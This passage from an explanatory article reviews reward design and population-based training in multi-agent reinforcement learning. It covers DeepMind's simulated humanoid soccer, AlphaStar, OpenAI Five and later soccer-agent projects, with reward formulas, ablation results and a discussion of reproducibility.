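Here μ₁ to μ₄ are the four priors, the β's are their shares in the mixture, which sum to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues used a mixture because a player needs different skills at different moments. The divergence from the mixture is at most the divergence from any one prior plus −ln β for that prior. If shooting has a share of 25%, a player that moves exactly like the shooting prior has a divergence of at most 1.4 (ln 4), however little it looks like dribbling. With a share of 5%, the limit is 3.0. A shaping reward for dribbling, by contrast, would keep its weight even when the player should shoot.

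Evolution therefore set 13 numbers besides the learning settings: four weights, four discount factors, four shares and λ. Liu and colleagues also acknowledged that, with a separate discount factor for each signal, choosing the action with the highest total estimate is not guaranteed to improve the policy. Pitis later demonstrated this problem with an example about work and play.

### Selection that allows for circles

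In 2019 the soccer researchers used Elo to select agents and Nash averaging only to choose test opponents. For the humanoids, they used Nash averaging for selection too. The program kept a table of wins and losses between every pair of agents, in which older results gradually counted for less. It calculated the Nash mixture from this table and set each agent's fitness to its expected win rate against that mixture.

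No agent can score above 0.5 on this measure, and every agent in the mixture scores exactly 0.5. These ties do no harm because the program replaced only the agent with the lowest fitness. Three teams that beat one another in a circle would all survive, but a team like A in the 2019 soccer test, which ranked fifth by Elo although it usually avoided losing to the top-rated team, might be replaced. A replaced agent received the network of another agent chosen uniformly at random, possibly the second-worst player, so good reward weights spread mainly because the worst ones were removed.

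The program also began making each team from two copies of one agent, so each side's result reflected a single set of reward weights. In the earlier projects, an agent with good weights could lose because of a poor teammate. The drawback of the new arrangement was that players practised only with teammates that played as they did.

### Did the rewards produce the teamwork?

The evidence of teamwork includes off-ball scoring opportunity, a measure from human football analytics. To estimate how likely a player without the ball is to score next, it multiplies the probabilities that the ball goes to a given place, that the player controls it there, and that a shot from there goes in. Liu and colleagues found that this measure rose significantly during training, although no reward was based on it.

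Part of the rise may come from better shooting rather than better teamwork. The researchers refitted the model, including the chance of scoring from each distance, to each saved version of the agent. A player that shot better would therefore get a higher score for standing in the same place.

They also trained four versions of the system, with three separate populations of each:

| Version | Result |
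|---|---|
| Full system | Best, with similarly high performance in all three populations |
| Drill priors, rewards only for scoring and conceding | Learned to score, but moved slowly and could not get up after a fall |
| All four rewards, no drill priors | Rolled across the pitch in two populations, and hit the ball by hand in the third |
| Full system plus two teamwork rewards | Played well, but generally worse than the full system |

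One of the two teamwork rewards was for kicking the ball towards a teammate and the other was for spreading out. With them, the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average. Evolution could in principle have prevented this by shrinking the two new weights to almost nothing, but it did not. The new rewards added two weights and two discount factors, raising the number of settings from 13 to 17. Liu and colleagues wrote that PBT seemed to have difficulty tuning the larger number, possibly because a population of 16 was too small.

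All four versions used PBT, so the comparison doesn't show how fixed weights would have done. The analysis covered behaviour rather than how the weights changed during training, so it doesn't show whether the weight on running at the ball fell as it had in 2019. In one passage of play that the researchers examined in detail, the value estimate for running at the ball was still the largest of the four overall, and the estimate for scoring rose only around the shot.

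### AlphaStar and human games

In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and Dalibard, who had worked on DeepMind's earlier research with populations, were co-authors, but AlphaStar's population had a different purpose.

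AlphaStar's networks first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, which alone put them above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then trained them to win as often as possible, using two extra signals. Some agents received a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, and all received a penalty when their choices drifted from those of the network trained only on human games. The researchers chose both signals, and the paper's main text describes no search over their weights.

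The population, called a league, supplied opponents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played a mixture of past and present players, weighted towards those they found hardest to beat. Three "main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters periodically restarted from the imitation network to keep the league varied, whereas copying successful agents in PBT tends to make a population more alike.

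Human games gave agents much of the guidance that shaping rewards had given in Capture the Flag. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that an agent exploring at random is very unlikely to build a new kind of army and use it well over thousands of steps. In a simplified test, agents trained without human data had an Elo rating of 149, on a scale where a bot that never acts has 0, while agents that used human data in every way tested had 1,540. An agent that already plays well also learns more from a win or a loss, because the result depends on its choices. Neither Capture the Flag nor the 2019 soccer game used human games in training, and people would have had to play those games first.

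### OpenAI Five and hand-set weights

OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the team designed the reward function once, at the start, from its members' knowledge of the game. They made minor changes when new versions of the game came out, but their first choice of what to reward "worked fairly well". They modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, though they noted that its guarantees did not apply.

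Winning was worth 5, the death of a player's own character −1, and each unit of gold 0.006. Killing an enemy character helps the team but had a weight of −0.6, because the gold and experience from the kill already earned a large reward. Evolution in Capture the Flag could not have produced a correction like this, because mutation never changed a weight's sign.

The weights were not constant during a match. Characters grow much stronger as a match goes on, so late events would otherwise have swamped early ones. The program multiplied every reward except the one for the final result by

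0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the match began. After 45 minutes an event counted about a tenth as much as at the start, so winning became more important relative to everything else. In Capture the Flag, a pickup had the same weight in the first minute and the last.

A further setting, team spirit, controlled how far the five players shared their rewards. If a player's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, then the player received

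r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

With τ = 0.3, a player who earned 1 while its teammates earned nothing would receive 0.76, and each teammate 0.06. Berner and colleagues wanted full sharing (τ = 1) in the end, but found that less sharing gave clearer feedback early in training. Like the researchers who evolved reward weights, they concluded that beginners and experts need different rewards, but they chose the change by hand.

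OpenAI Five was a single training run, without a population of competing reward tables. It played its latest version in 80% of matches and older versions in the rest, for 180 days of training spread over ten months. Experiments were so large and expensive that the team left some major choices untested. Training even a few such agents with different rewards would have multiplied the cost.

Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller agent only on wins and losses, with a much longer horizon. Its discount factor was 0.99996, so at the start of a 20,000-step match a win was worth about 45% of its full value. The agent learned to beat a scripted bot consistently, although it needed far more training than one with shaped rewards. In Capture the Flag, where the discount factor was 0.99, an agent trained on match results learned nothing. The short horizon may have contributed as much to this failure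 as the rarity of the reward, though the games and the scale of training differ too much to be sure.

### Soccer without a large population

In a 2021 preprint, Samtani and colleagues at the University of Chile returned to the 2019 soccer game and wrote that the original method's disadvantage was the extremely large amount of computation it required. They replaced the population with three stages of training. An agent first learned to score alone, and agents from each stage then became the fixed opponents in the next.

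Their hand-set reward made goals much more valuable than progress towards them. In a match of 900 steps, a goal is worth 90, and a player earns 9 for first getting within reach of the ball. Approaching the ball over the whole length of the pitch earns at most about 1, because the reward measures distance as a share of the pitch's diagonal. After the first touch, players also gained reward by moving the ball towards the opponents' goal and lost it by letting the ball approach their own. Agents with this reward succeeded far more often than agents rewarded only for goals.

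These weights did not change during training. The opponents were fixed too, so an agent's success rates could be compared throughout a stage. But the final opponents had learned to play one against one and could not coordinate, so the success rate did not measure how well the agents played against good teamwork.

### Robots and recent soccer agents

The amount of training required is a bigger problem with real robots. The simulated humanoids trained for 80 billion steps of 0.03 seconds, or about 76 years of play. Liu and colleagues wrote that their method was not suitable for learning directly on robots, partly because it needed so much data and partly for safety reasons. They also wrote that players trained in simulation could not simply be transferred to a robot. DeepMind later worked with a small two-legged robot in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement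 Learning* (2023).

Fixed rewards also let researchers compare learning methods by how much reward their agents earn. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments* (2025) compares the average reward over time of four methods on simulated NAO robots, four to a team. If each agent had evolved its own reward function, one could earn more simply because its reward weights were larger, and the researchers would have to compare match results instead.

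*R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connected the long-running RoboCup 2D soccer simulator to modern learning software. Its environment offers shaping rewards based on expected possession value, an estimate from football analytics of how promising the current possession is. The humanoid project used a similar measure only to judge play after training. If the reward is the change in this estimate from one step to the next, it comes close to the safe kind of bonus described by Ng, Harada and Russell. The quality of the reward would then depend more on the estimate than on a set of weights.

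Later work has also trained populations without evolving their rewards. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes a way to train a varied set of partners by adding a bonus for actions that are rare in the population. The paper gives the bonus as α log π̄(a), where π̄(a) is the average probability that the population's agents choose action a, and α is a weight. That formula would reward common actions, so it probably lacks a minus sign. With the sign, an action with an average probability of 10% earns a bonus of 2.3α, and one with 90% earns 0.1α. The bonus addresses the loss of variety that copying causes, but it uses the same formula for every agent.

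*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports a method that keeps only the copying from PBT and never changes the agents' learning settings. Eight agents learn a series of tasks, and after every ten updates of each agent, the worst fifth copy the networks of agents in the best fifth. The eight take turns so that their total computation equals that of a single ordinary agent, which leaves each with an eighth of the updates. On HalfCheetah, a task that needs many updates, a single agent limited to an eighth of them scored 0.77 on the paper's scale of learning, against 0.98 for the population. Copying therefore made up for most of the missing updates on this task. Doulazmi and colleagues had also credited copying with a sizeable share of PBT's gains.

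### Has anyone reproduced the original results?

None of these later projects repeated either original experiment. The humanoid project came closest in method, and its three populations reached a similar standard from different random starts. But it came from the same laboratory, and Liu and Lever were among the lead authors on both soccer papers. It also changed the bodies, the rewards and the selection rule, so it can't confirm the particular weight changes reported in 2019.

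Samtani and colleagues were independent and used the same game, but with different training. They checked their players against some of the 2019 statistics:

| Statistic | 2019 agents, Liu and colleagues | 2021 agents, Samtani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed towards the ball | Rose, then fell | Rose, dropped sharply, then rose steadily |
| Time teammates spent at least 5 metres apart | Fell, then rose | No similar rise |
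| Passes over 10 metres | Caught up with interceptions | Caught up with interceptions |

Long passing therefore appeared without evolved rewards, but spreading out did not. Samtani and colleagues described their players' coordination as less explicit than in the original. Their players also trained far less, so the difference does not show that evolved weights caused the spreading out.

Another laboratory could attempt the soccer experiment, since DeepMind released the game. But repeating the longest runs in full would require training 32 agents on 50 billion replayed frames each, or 1.6 trillion frames per population. Showing that the reward weights change in the same way each time would require several such populations.
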